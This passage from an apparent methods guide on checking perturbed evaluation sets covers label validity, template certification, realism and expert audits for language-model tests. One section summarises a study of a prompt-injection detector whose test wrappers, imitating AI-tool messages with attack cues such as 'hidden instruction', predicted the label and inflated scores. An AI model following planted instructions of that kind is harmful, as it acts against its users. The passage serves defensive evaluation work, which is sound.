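| 3 | 341 | 59% | 74% |
| 4 | 435 | 46% | 67% |

The first deletion spoiled 10% of the questions, and each further deletion spoiled about 20% of those still usable, though the last column assumes 10% throughout. The rate probably rose because a reader can often guess one missing word from the rest of a short question, but each deletion leaves fewer words to guess from.

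The pattern was similar in the other datasets. With up to four deletions, the usable share ranged from 43% for news stories to 57% for a question-answering set. Replacing words with synonyms left more examples usable. In TREC, the usable share fell from 84% with one replacement to 65% with up to four.

These figures overstate how often the original label stayed correct. When an edit made a different label correct, the annotators changed the label and counted the item as usable.

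In a separate study, 20 participants judged texts edited with deletions, synonyms, negations or changes of word order. They judged that 39% still fitted their label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. For milder edits, such as typing errors, repeated words and changes of tense, they judged that 94% of the texts kept their meaning.

Moradi and Samwald filtered the deletions, synonyms and negations before testing models, but not the word-order changes. On TREC, changing the word order lowered the score of BERT, then a widely used language model, from 90.4 to 74.5. Some of that drop may come from questions that no longer made sense.

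For the hospital, this means testing a template with the number of insertions it plans to use. Inserted sentences may do less damage than deletions, but their effects can combine. "Her sister ate the same meal" or "Her sister is in intensive care" might each leave the vomiting patient's triage unchanged, but together they suggest a dangerous case of food poisoning.

### Certifying a template before use

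Gull and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they checked their templates, which generate new problems instead of editing real ones. Each template is a short program that picks plausible numbers, writes an engineering problem and calculates the solution. All 150 templates went through three checks.

In the first check, a program used random seeds to generate 500 versions of the problem from each template, and confirmed that every printed result followed from the printed numbers. All the templates passed. This check can catch faults that appear only with unusual values, but it would miss a wrong formula applied consistently.

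Three language models then reviewed each template's code along with three of its problems. They passed 126 templates and flagged 24 as doubtful. The researchers checked 45 claims from the models' explanations and found 34 correct. After revisions, 147 templates passed.

Human experts did the final check, three for each of five branches of engineering. Each expert reviewed 30 real templates mixed with four that contained a planted error, without knowing which were which. For every template, the expert solved one problem by hand before seeing the official solution. In 44 of the 45 cases where the expert's answer differed from the official one, the expert rejected the template.

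Every expert caught every planted error in their branch (60 of 60 readings). The experts also rejected, by majority, 15 of the 147 templates that the language models had passed. The benchmark uses 15 problems per template, so without the expert review it would have included 225 problems from rejected templates.

Every rejected or altered template went back to the same three experts, who each solved a problem that none of them had seen. In the first round, 22 templates were rejected by at least one expert, and five of those were rejected again in the second. The experts needed six rounds to approve all 150 templates unanimously. One late objection was that a problem described compressing organic compounds at temperatures that would have broken them down.

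The planted errors show only that the experts were attentive to wrong constants, unit conversions, signs and printed results. None tested whether the experts would notice that a question left out something its answer depended on. Gull and colleagues examined that problem separately for a few templates. A hospital that borrows the method should plant templates whose effect on the answer is medical and easy to overlook, such as the one about relatives' drugs with toddlers included.

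### Templates that predict the label

A template can spoil a test even if every label stays correct. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector for prompt injection, which is text meant to slip hostile instructions into an AI system. Their test set has 5,000 texts, about 70% of them malicious. Roughly two thirds of the 5,000 consist of a source text inside one of five fixed wrappers, which imitate messages between an AI system and its tools.

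The wrappers depended on the label. Four appeared only around malicious texts and contained signs of an attack, such as the phrase "hidden instruction". The fifth was neutral and appeared only around harmless texts. As a result, a rule that checked only for those four wrappers found 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. A set of 93 hand-written detection patterns found 61.05%.

The wrappers also improved the detector's results. If every text it blocked or referred to a person counts as flagged, the detector caught 85.84% of the malicious texts among the distinct, unwrapped texts and 94.77% in the whole test set. Its false-alarm rate was 21.13% on the unwrapped texts and 11.70% overall.

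The wrapped texts might have been easier to classify, so the researchers compared the same texts with and without their wrappers. Wrapping raised the share of malicious texts that the detector flagged from 86.00% to 97.99%, and lowered the share of harmless texts it flagged from 21.15% to 3.21%. The wrappers themselves therefore moved the results towards the right answer in both groups.

An impact test on malicious texts alone would have missed this fault. A malicious text is still malicious inside a hostile wrapper, so the measured impact would be zero. The same wrapper would probably change the correct label of a harmless text, because the wrapper itself contains an attack. Evaluators therefore need to first test and then use each template on source items with every label.

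Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend using neutral wrappers for both groups and recording which source each item came from. They also recommend reporting results for unwrapped texts separately, along with the score of a rule that uses only the wrapper. Recording sources matters because copies make a test set look larger than it is. Their 5,000 texts, for example, come from at most 1,286 independent sources.

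### Results that depend on one wording

Two wordings of a template can keep the correct answer the same and still produce different results. Seshadri and colleagues reworded the templates of four bias tests by hand, and a small group of language-processing experts voted on which rewordings to keep. One test measures whether a sentiment model scores sentences about men and women differently. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the conclusion. Most of these made a statistically significant difference disappear, but one reversed its direction.

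Another test measured the share of positive traits that a language model associated more with men than with women. The share was about 22% with the template "[person] is [trait]", 67% with "was" in place of "is", and 6% with "can be described as". An evaluator who used only one of these templates could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

Averaging over several templates helps only if the mix is sensible. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) compares direct and indirect templates on a version of BERT. For empathy, the indirect templates gave a bias score of 2.49 and the direct ones gave 0.07, which was too small to count as bias. All the templates together gave 0.99, which depends on how many of each kind the researchers included.

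Newer models can also be sensitive to wording, though not always. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the residents of places around the world on qualities such as intelligence. An unbiased model's ratings should not correlate with local living conditions. The researchers tested the original prompt and four variants on 500 places.

The finding held for one model, Jev-1.14. When it received only map coordinates, it rated people in poorer places as less intelligent under every wording, and its ratings had correlations of −0.72 to −0.76 with infant mortality.

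The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna depended more on the prompt. With place names, reversing the rating scale moved the correlation from −0.62 to −0.01. With coordinates, the same change raised the model's rate of refusing to rate intelligence from 10% to 61%.

Calculation problems may be less sensitive to rewording. When Gull and colleagues paraphrased 275 of their engineering problems but kept all the numbers, units and symbols, no model's score changed significantly.

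An evaluator can write several wordings of each template, test each one and report the range of results. Keeping only the wordings with the largest or smallest effect on a model would again make the test's contents depend on that model's responses.

### Weak and strong distractors

Selecting templates for low impact tends to favour bland ones, such as a remark that the bus was late. A model that changes a triage decision because of that remark has clearly made a mistake, so a failure is stronger evidence of a flaw. But a pass is weaker evidence of robustness, because a model that ignores the late bus may still be misled by a mention of a sister's illness.

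*†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) instead used distractors that are closely tied to the original problem but cannot affect the calculation. It added them to 1,250 arithmetic problems in Bangla, making three versions of each problem, each with a different type of distractor. The table illustrates the types with a problem about a boy who has 18 marbles and gives away 10, and applies the same ideas to the vomiting patient.

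| Type of distractor | In the marble problem | In the triage note |
|---|---|---|
| Related entity: a similar quantity that belongs to someone else | His cousin has 7 marbles. | Her sister vomited for five days. |
| Orthogonal attribute: a different property of the same thing | Each marble weighs 5 grams. | She is 162 cm tall. |
| Null-effect event: something that did not happen or was undone | He planned to buy 6 more but didn't. | She planned to take a painkiller for her headache but didn't. |

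A language model wrote only the added sentences and chose where to put them, so the original wording did not change. Of a possible 3,750 edited problems, 3,685 remained after a second check by GPT-4.1 and a review by a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training.

The distractors were hard for the models, which were fairly small. One model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Related entities had the highest error rates, between 46% and 94%, compared with 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes and 27% to 86% for null-effect events. These rates include mistakes the distractors didn't cause, since some models also got many of the unedited problems wrong. Still, the distractors that most resembled the requested quantity were the most disruptive, and a pool of bland templates would leave them out.

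The marble distractors, like those in GSM-DC, don't change the answer because they stay outside a fixed calculation, but a triage decision has no such calculation. The sister's five days of vomiting may point to a shared infection, and mentioning a painkiller the patient never took still shows that she has a headache. Her height is probably harmless. Anchored distractors in a medical test therefore need the same impact check as any other template, and related-entity distractors are likely to fail it more often than remarks about the bus.

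## Checking that edited items are realistic

A hospital that tests a triage model wants to know how often the model will fail on notes its nurses write. Failures on edited notes help predict this only if the edited notes resemble the nurses' notes.

Stress tests and security tests have different purposes. A stress test looks for faults, including rare ones that might appear only once in millions of ordinary notes. A security test assumes an attacker who will send whatever works. No radiologist would hide instructions to a model inside a scan, but an attacker might, so a security test should include such scans. Chang and colleagues treat stress tests and clinically plausible tests as complementary. A stress test's failure rate is not a forecast of the failure rate in routine use.

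Even an attack may need to look natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news has to get past an automatic detector and then convince human readers, so an edit that gets past the detector but turns the story into gibberish fails. If nobody reads a system's inputs, an attack on it doesn't need to look natural. An evaluator should therefore state who would plausibly send the input and who, if anyone, would read it.

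### How many medical tests are plausible

Chang and colleagues searched seven databases and preprint servers for studies from January 2023 to September 2025 that tested the robustness of language models in medicine. They found 33. Two physicians coded whether each study's tests resembled real clinical interactions. They coded 11 studies as "yes", 19 as "no" and three as "mixed".

The answer was "yes" only if a practising clinician could plausibly ask the question in routine work. The information could be wrong or incomplete, because real notes often are. The physicians sorted the 19 implausible studies by what was wrong with them.

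| Violation | Studies | Example | A plausible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation: an intent to deceive that would not arise in care | 15 | Asking the model to explain why a wrong answer is correct | A patient misremembers a dose, and the doctor asks for help in clarifying it |
| Attribute mutation: a change to a basic fact about the patient | 1 | Swapping the patient's gender | A later note corrects an error in the record |
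| Workflow violation: a format that no clinical process produces | 3 | Replacing key medical terms with a masking symbol | The note lists a result as "not available" |

Of the 19 studies that involved an expert whose field matched the subject, eight had plausible tests, compared with three of the other 14. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small, and some experts only assessed the models' answers. Chang and colleagues think plausible tests are most likely when clinicians help at every stage, from defining the problem to the final interpretation, but they found that clinicians rarely do.

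Chang and colleagues call their three-level scale preliminary and partly subjective. It also gives a whole study one code even if its edits vary widely, and it mixes up the tester's intent with the input the model receives. The physicians classed Vishwanath and colleagues' distractors as intentional misrepresentation, along with Safrai's 2024 study of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice. A stray remark in a note may be irrelevant or silly, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Yet they coded Shoval's 2025 study of conformity in psychiatric assessment as plausible, although it follows Solomon Asch's experiments, where actors deliberately gave wrong answers. That code is defensible because colleagues in a real clinic can be wrong, but patients and nurses there also make small talk, so edits that add it could be coded as plausible too.

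The figure of 11 in 33 is therefore a rough estimate. It supports the claim that many medical robustness tests are a poor guide to routine use, but a different rule for distractors would change the count.

### Is the code for MedPerturb fair?

The only study under attribute mutation is *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which compared how language models and medical students respond when a case stays the same but its presentation changes. Of the data set's 800 texts, 200 are unedited and the other 600 fall into six equal groups: gender swapped, gender removed, hesitant wording, expressive wording, a simulated conversation between doctor and patient, and a summary of one.

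Chang and colleagues quote the instruction "Please swap the gender in the following text" as their example of a violation. Llama-3-8B, the model that wrote the edits, received that instruction. The tested models saw only the finished text and a question, such as whether the patient should come to a clinic. A note about a man with a sore knee is just as plausible if an earlier version described a woman.

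The physicians followed their own rule, which covers any study with explicit instructions to make a swap. But the rule is based on how researchers made an item, while realism depends on the item itself. Even if all the swaps were implausible, they are only 100 of the 600 edited texts, so "mixed" would be a fairer code than "no".

Other edits in MedPerturb are easier to criticise as unrealistic. To make the wording more expressive, Gourabathina and colleagues told the model to add words such as "wow", "woah" and "really". They concede that the results may reflect the model's habits more than the way patients write.

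The summaries are probably the most realistic edits, since clinics already use language models to summarise. The 36 medical students recommended self-care over 30% more often, and tests or referrals about 20% less often, after reading summaries than after reading the original cases. The models' average recommendations barely changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have hidden or left out relevant facts. If so, the correct decision may have changed too. The students had limited experience and often disagreed with each other, so their answers don't establish which decisions were correct.

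The study also reports that models are more sensitive than people to gender and style, but this finding is less secure. Its measure, mutual information, is higher when the answer to one version of a case better predicts the answer to the other. Mutual information cannot be high if the answers hardly vary, and the models almost never recommended self-care. For example, a model that recommends self-care in 2% of cases and never changes its answer between versions would score 0.14 bits. It would look less stable than a reader who recommends self-care half the time and changes a quarter of the answers, because that reader would score 0.19 bits.

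### What readers notice in edited text

One way to check realism is to ask readers whether a text looks altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 adults about film and business reviews. Nine word-replacing attacks, including TextFooler, had altered some of the reviews. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order. They labeled each review's sentiment and guessed whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

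Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They suspected that a computer was involved in 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. The table shows five of the nine attacks.

| Source of the text | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
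| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |

Readers found BAE's reviews less suspicious than those from most other methods, but gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. Kuleshov's reviews nearly always kept their label, but readers found almost two thirds of them suspicious. Which of the two methods an evaluator preferred would therefore depend on whether they checked only realism or only labels.

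The suspicion rates are probably higher than in ordinary reading, because the questionnaire told participants that a program had altered some texts. The 21% rate for unaltered reviews is therefore an essential baseline. Without it, a reader might take every suspicion as evidence of a bad edit.

When an attack had replaced more words, participants found the review less clear and suspected it more often, but the number of replaced words had no detectable effect on whether they gave the original label. The reviews had at most 50 words, and all the altered ones had already fooled a classifier, so the result may not hold for long notes or for edits that weren't selected for fooling a classifier.

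Oddly, participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews in which they saw grammatical errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. As more words were replaced, participants seemed to find fewer errors, while an automatic checker found more. The researchers conclude that perceived errors do not explain suspicion.

A simpler explanation may be that the answers were scored backwards. The questionnaire asked whether each text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant the participant saw no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, both results are reversed, and bad grammar actually made readers more suspicious.

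A separate question avoids this ambiguity. Participants saw each original review together with its altered version and judged whether the edit had introduced errors. They answered "yes" for 40.6% of the pairs, while the automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7% of the altered reviews, so such a checker is a poor substitute for readers.

### Starting from real mistakes

An evaluator can also make edits realistic by basing them on what people write. For typing errors, the evaluator can collect real messages, count how often each kind of error occurs, and insert errors at similar rates.

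*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how unrealistic edits can become without this check. It cites research suggesting that roughly 14% of health search queries contain a typing error. In its own test, every edited item has errors, at levels of 10%, 30% or 50% of all characters. One sample question has 114 characters, so even the lowest level would mean about eleven errors, although the printed version has two.

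Joshi and colleagues' other edits may also be unrealistic. A program replaced words with similar-sounding ones, which turned "How did" into "How deed". Another edit deleted words without leaving a gap, so "quality of life in" became "quality of in". They describe the deletions as redaction, but people who redact documents usually leave a visible mark.

In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. This is encouraging, since most real messages contain far fewer errors than the edited ones. The large drops are harder to interpret because they may come from levels of damage that a clinic would rarely see. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are synthetic and plan to use real user data.

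Copying real errors works best when the evaluator also records where they occurred, because a misspelling common in patients' messages may never appear in a laboratory report. Planted errors also need checking, since they may not resemble the mistakes people make.

### Asking experts

Domain experts can spot problems that a general reader would miss, such as a drug the hospital never prescribes. The count by Chang and colleagues suggests that involving an expert somewhere in a study is not enough. The expert needs a specific question about each item, such as "Could this note have come from your department?"

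The hospital should mix unedited notes with the edited ones without revealing which are which. If the experts reject 20% of the real notes, a 25% rejection rate for the edited ones is little cause for concern. The hospital should also ask people who write triage notes to judge the mix, since a senior specialist may know more medicine but less about how nurses phrase things. Native speakers are not always the best judges either. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people with professional-level English recognised altered texts more accurately than native speakers.

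### Telling real items from synthetic ones

In a discrimination test, a judge sees real and artificial items and tries to tell them apart. If the judge does no better than chance, the artificial items pass, at least with that judge. But a score near 50% can also come from a test that was too small or a judge that wasn't really trying to tell them apart.

In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had a language model write 10,000 course reviews from scratch. To make the reviews more realistic, they first ran three rounds in which a model judged 30 real and 30 synthetic reviews, one at a time. After the first two rounds, another model rewrote the generation instructions to remove the clues the judge had noticed.

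In the last round, the judge answered 26 of 60 items correctly, an accuracy of 0.4333. This does not differ significantly from guessing, but that alone does not show that the reviews were indistinguishable. The 95% interval, a range of true accuracies compatible with the result, ran from 0.3157 to 0.5590. Aperstein and Apartsin had decided in advance to claim equivalence only if accuracy was within 0.10 of chance (between 0.40 and 0.60). The interval extends below 0.40, so they correctly made no such claim. An accuracy of 0.32 would mean that the judge could partly separate the two groups but had the labels reversed, so it would not show that the reviews were highly realistic.

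A larger test could have been conclusive. If a judge is guessing, about 260 items give an 80% chance that the whole interval falls between 0.40 and 0.60.

The judge also called 56 of the 60 reviews real, including all 30 synthetic ones, and more items would not have fixed this problem. All 26 of its correct answers were for real reviews. A judge that calls everything real scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, however bad the synthetic items are, so evaluators should report the results for real and synthetic items separately.

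The rewritten instructions also targeted clues that this judge had found. In a separate run, Aperstein and Apartsin used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, and it flagged 97.5% of the whole synthetic reviews but only 15% of the real ones. So even when one judge performs near chance, another run can detect almost all the synthetic reviews.

In the same run, GPT-5.4 flagged only 37% of single synthetic sentences, a lower rate than for whole synthetic reviews. It flagged 19% of documents assembled from unrelated sentences taken from real reviews, so a lack of coherence does not explain the high rate for whole synthetic reviews. Small signs of artificial style seem to add up over a longer text.

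In a perturbed test set, an inserted sentence is short, so a judge may miss it even if its style is artificial. But a judge may also notice an edit because of a slightly polished phrase, which has no bearing on whether a nurse could have mentioned the fact. Asking judges for their reasons helps separate clues about style from objections to the content, such as "this patient would never have had that test".

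### Comparing frequencies with field data

A set of items can be unrealistic even if each one is believable. Aperstein and Apartsin counted how often course reviews that covered several topics expressed the same sentiment about all of them. The share was between 50% and 72% in three collections of real reviews, but only 22% in the synthetic reviews.

Students who like a course tend to praise most of it. The generator of synthetic course reviews set the sentiment for each topic independently, so it often combined praise for the lectures with complaints about the exams. Any one such review is plausible, so a judge who reads reviews one at a time would have no reason to object. The researchers addressed this by choosing an overall attitude first and letting it influence the sentiment for each topic. Models trained on the resulting reviews were better at judging sentiment in real ones.

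A hospital can make the same kind of comparison by counting how often its real notes mention relatives' medicines, late buses or missing test results. It needs these frequencies to predict the model's error rate in use from a test result. Suppose mentioning a relative's medicines raises the error rate from 5% to 15%, and 2% of real notes contain such a remark. These remarks then add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate in use. If the hospital inserted one into every test note, the test would show an increase of ten points.

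### When model-written items look right but are too easy

Evaluators increasingly ask language models to write edits. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) studied the effects of this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* They used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests written by people, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage.

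One CondaQA passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. An edit narrows the exception to the car, and the question is whether the man could still use his guitar.

Here, "valid" means an item follows the original writing guidelines. The first prompts produced mostly invalid questions. The researchers then had the model write several questions for each passage and filtered them with further model calls. In larger samples, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

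Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared model-written and human-written items without being told which were which. The table shows the share of items they judged valid, along with one team member's separate judgement of the model-written items.

| Type of item | Human-written | Model-written | Model-written, judged by a team member |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 58% | 65% | 77% |
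| CondaQA paraphrases | 65% | 77% | 90% |
| CondaQA edits to what is negated | 61% | 65% | 87% |
| CondaQA edits that remove the negation | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| DROP questions | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| DROP edits that add a reasoning step | 84% | 78% | 53% |

Each row covers only 31 or 32 items of each kind, so a three-point gap is a single item. Still, the model-written items looked at least comparable, and for several types the researchers preferred them. Gill and colleagues suggest that these items were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally. The last row shows how much qualified judges can disagree about the same items.

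The model-written versions were still easier. All seven models tested scored significantly higher on the generated DROP questions and edits than on the originals. Most also did better on the generated CondaQA items, but Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the human-written ones, especially where an edit had removed the negation. The models also ranked differently on the two versions of CondaQA, so using the generated version could lead a buyer to choose a different model.

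Some of the gap may have other causes. Gill and colleagues kept only generated questions on which at least two of three people agreed about the answer, which may have removed some hard ones. Faulty human-written items could also lower the models' scores. But people answer 91.9% of the original CondaQA questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3-mini answers 72.4% correctly, so faulty items are unlikely to explain most of the difficulty.

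The researchers who inspected the items were unlikely to notice this difference, because they were judging how well each item followed the guidelines. An evaluator who plans to use model-written edits can have people write a small matching set and run several models on both sets. If the scores or rankings differ, the evaluator can examine the items to see whether the human-written ones are harder or just contain more mistakes.

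## Having experts and models check the labels

Careful templates and realistic wording improve a test set, but an evaluator needs a label audit to find out how many of its labels are correct.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the hospital has finished a test set of 4,000 edited triage notes. It could audit the labels as follows:

1. Recruit people who make triage decisions at work, and test them on unedited notes with well-established answers.
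2. Show them what the model will see, including the instructions and answer options, but hide the stored label, the type of edit and every model's answer.
3. Mix in some unedited notes and some with edits known to change the answer, to measure how often the judges err in each direction.
4. Ask whether the note has a single best answer and, if so, which.
5. Have three judges assess each note separately, and save their answers before any discussion.
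6. Send split votes to a senior clinician, who may rule that a note is ambiguous.
7. Remove or repair the rejected notes, look for a common cause, and audit fresh notes after any repair.

The test in the first step matters because even trained judges can disagree with correct labels. *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* (Gholamian, Romani and colleagues, 2024) studied software that sorts products into categories from short descriptions. It reports that people need several months of training to do this well. The study's annotators sorted 100 products from each of two public catalogues and matched the stored labels only 76% and 72% of the time, even with the original descriptions. Whether the annotators or the catalogues were wrong, such judges could not confirm that 98% of a test set's labels are correct.

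Taking the majority vote of three judges reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each judge is wrong on 10% of notes and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. But clinicians tend to make the same mistake on difficult notes, so the real figure will be higher.

Removing the items that judges reject corrects only the part of the test set they saw. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested models that score each step in a chain of mathematical reasoning. They edited the chains by adding redundant steps, reordering steps or inserting words such as "clearly", none of which should make correct reasoning wrong. Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing judged 500 edited chains without knowing the type of edit or the models' scores. The judges found 1.1% of the chains with inserted words invalid, 3.6% of those with added steps and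 11.3% of those with reordered steps.

The team removed 313 of the 5,000 chains for being invalid or having unreadable outputs, which left 4,687. The judges would have flagged only about 57 of those 313, even if all 500 chains they audited had been reordered. Unless another check covered the chains outside the sample, about one in nine of the unaudited reordered chains would still be invalid.

Rejected items are more useful when they reveal a fault that affects other items. During *INFACT*'s construction, annotators traced recurring errors to causes such as a faulty question template, and the team then corrected all the affected items together.

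### Fresh answers and side-by-side comparisons

Judges can answer an edited item without seeing the original, or they can compare the two versions and decide whether the answer changed. The two methods tend to lead to different mistakes.

The three annotators for *INFACT* answered afresh, and a majority vote settled each item.

| Edit to the video | Questions still answerable | Original answer correct, among answerable questions |
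|---|---|---|
| Compression | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 100% | 99.5% |
| Noise designed to fool models | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Garbled, badly timed subtitles | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Irrelevant captions | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading captions | 94.0% | 94.5% |

The last column leaves out unanswerable questions, so the label validity rate for misleading captions is 0.94 × 0.945, or about 89%. A reader who saw only the 94.5% would think that 5.5% of the items were faulty, rather than about 11%.

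Some of those items may still be correctly labeled, because a judge who answers the question from scratch can be misled by the same distractor as a model. For example, a misleading caption might say that someone is closing a door while the video shows them opening it. If two of three annotators trust the caption, the audit counts the label as wrong even though the video supports it.

Fresh answers also differ because clinicians ordinarily disagree. Suppose triage has two possible outcomes and each clinician picks the usual one 90% of the time. If one clinician reads the original note and another reads the edited one, they will differ on 18% of notes even when the edit is harmless. An edit that changes the correct answer in 2% of notes would be hard to detect among those disagreements.

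The audit therefore needs a baseline from the unedited data. Gholamian and colleagues removed some words from product descriptions and abbreviated others. Their annotators matched the stored labels for 76% and 72% of products in the two catalogues before the edits, and for 72% and 67% after. Agreement fell by only four and five points, but a reader who saw only the later results might conclude that the edits had spoiled about 30% of the labels. The falls are themselves uncertain, because there were only 100 products per catalogue. A fall of four points could mean that the annotators lost four correct answers, or that they lost fourteen and gained ten.

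The annotators also matched each edited description to the closest of several similar, unedited ones. The category of the match was correct for 97% and 95% of products. Gholamian and colleagues conclude that the edits made the task harder but left the meaning intact. However, finding a match is easier than choosing among hundreds of categories, and the annotators did not do the same matching with the original descriptions. The result shows that most edited descriptions still contain enough information to find a similar product, which is weaker evidence of intact meaning than choosing the correct category from the description alone.

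A side-by-side comparison removes much of this noise, because one judge applies the same standard to both versions. But the judge may assume that a one-sentence difference is too small to matter, or may become suspicious of a harmless sentence because it is the only difference. The comparison also misses labels that were wrong from the start, because it tests whether *O*(*T*(*x*)) = *O*(*x*), while a fresh answer tests whether *O*(*T*(*x*)) equals the stored label *y*.

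With either method, judges should be asked whether the label is still correct, because they can miss a changed label if they look only for a changed meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, had two annotators compare 290 sentences with edited versions. Some of the sentences asked whether the user was talking to a person or a chatbot. In one, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" became "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the meanings as very similar, but they noticed that the new sentence no longer asked about the chatbot, so its label was wrong.

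The wording of the question can also change the result. Shihab and colleagues found that 94.1% of the reordered reasoning chains kept the same final answer, but only 88.7% still had sound reasoning. The second figure is the relevant one for testing a model that scores reasoning.

The hospital can combine the two methods. Judges first label the edited note without seeing the original, and save their answers. Where an answer differs from the stored label, they then read the original and say whether the edit explains the difference. They should also compare some pairs where their answer matched the label, in case they overlooked the added sentence.

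### Letting judges answer "ambiguous"

Some edited items have no single correct answer. If judges can only mark a label "correct" or "incorrect", they have to guess on these items, and many will keep the original label because they can't show that it is wrong.

Casadio and colleagues let their two annotators answer "unsure", and both chose it more often than "incorrect". Of the 290 edited sentences, the first annotator judged 252 labels correct and 13 incorrect, and was unsure about 25. The second judged 244 correct and 17 incorrect, and was unsure about 29. If the form had offered only "correct" and "incorrect", the first annotator could have judged between 87% and 96% of the labels correct.

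The form should record why a judge is unsure. Two triage decisions may both be defensible, the note may lack a necessary fact, or the judge may not know enough. Only the first two are faults in the item. When two annotators checked medical questions that a language model had rephrased, one was unsure about 26% of them and the other about 8%. Some of that uncertainty probably came from the annotators rather than the questions, so an item should go to another expert when the first doesn't know enough to judge it.

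The hospital should leave ambiguous notes out of any score that assumes one right answer. It could also accept every defensible decision, or add "ask for more information" as an option and count it as correct when a fact is missing.

### Agreeing on the rate but not on the items

Two annotators can report similar pass rates and still disagree about which items pass. Casadio and colleagues edited chatbot questions with simple rules, such as deleting a word. One annotator judged that about 88% of these edited questions kept their label, and the other judged that about 85% did. Over all 290 sentences, the rates were 87% and 84%. But the intraclass correlation for the annotators' label judgements was only 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance.

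The pass rates alone don't determine how many sentences both annotators approved. The number could be anywhere from 206 (71%) to 244 (84%).

High pass rates can go with low agreement. For example, two clinicians might each judge whether an edit changed the correct decision in each of 200 notes.

| | Second clinician: unchanged | Second clinician: changed |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: unchanged | 180 | 8 |
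| First clinician: changed | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 184 notes, or 92%. But each says "unchanged" for 94% of notes, so they would often agree even if they answered at random at that rate. The expected agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29.

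If each clinician had instead said "changed" for half of the notes and they had still agreed on 92%, the expected agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

The audit is still useful despite the low kappa. Both clinicians think most labels are correct, which supports using the test set. But they agreed on only four of the 20 notes that at least one of them flagged, so the share of faulty notes is 2% if the hospital counts notes that both flagged and 10% if it counts notes that either flagged. The hospital also has no firm basis for deciding which notes to remove. Publishing the four counts behind kappa shows all this better than publishing kappa alone.

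Unclear instructions can also cause disagreement. Casadio and colleagues found that one of their annotators counted spelling mistakes as bad grammar and the other didn't. For the chatbot questions edited by simple rules, one annotator gave the top grammar mark to 57% and the other to 8%. A short trial followed by a discussion would probably have revealed the difference before the main audit.

The scoring codes may also have distorted the intraclass correlation of 0.29. The annotators entered 1 for "correct", 2 for "incorrect" and 3 for "unsure", and an intraclass correlation treats these codes as quantities. If the researchers used the codes unchanged, "correct" and "unsure" counted as further apart than "correct" and "incorrect". A measure designed for categories, such as kappa, avoids this problem.

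Shihab and colleagues report much better agreement. Their three judges reached a *Krippendorff's alpha* of 0.82. This measure works for any number of judges and equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. If the figure refers to the verdicts "valid" and "invalid", and about 5% of the chains were invalid, any two judges disagreed on only about 2% of chains. In that case, the judges must have flagged mostly the same chains, which is a good reason to remove those chains.

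Judges can agree and still be wrong. Three doctors who treat only adults might all approve a note in which a drowsy toddler's grandmother takes glipizide, without considering that the child may have swallowed her pills and developed low blood sugar.

### How many items to check

Suppose the judges find 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 200 notes. The estimated label validity rate is 95%, with a 95% interval from about 91% to 97%. For a rate *p* and a sample of *n* items, the margin of error is roughly

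1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many items. When about 95% of the labels are correct, a margin of three points needs about 200 items, two points about 460 and one point about 1,800. If all 200 sampled labels are correct, as in some of the *INFACT* samples, up to about 1.5% of the labels in the whole set could still be wrong by the earlier 3/*n* rule.

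A random sample may include too few of the riskiest edits to estimate their error rate precisely. Suppose 800 of the hospital's 4,000 notes mention a relative's illness and 11% of their labels are wrong, while the other 3,200 contain bland remarks and 1% of their labels are wrong. A random sample of 200 would include only about 40 of the riskier notes, giving a margin of error of about ten points for that group. Sampling 100 notes from each group, a form of *stratification*, reduces that margin to about six points.

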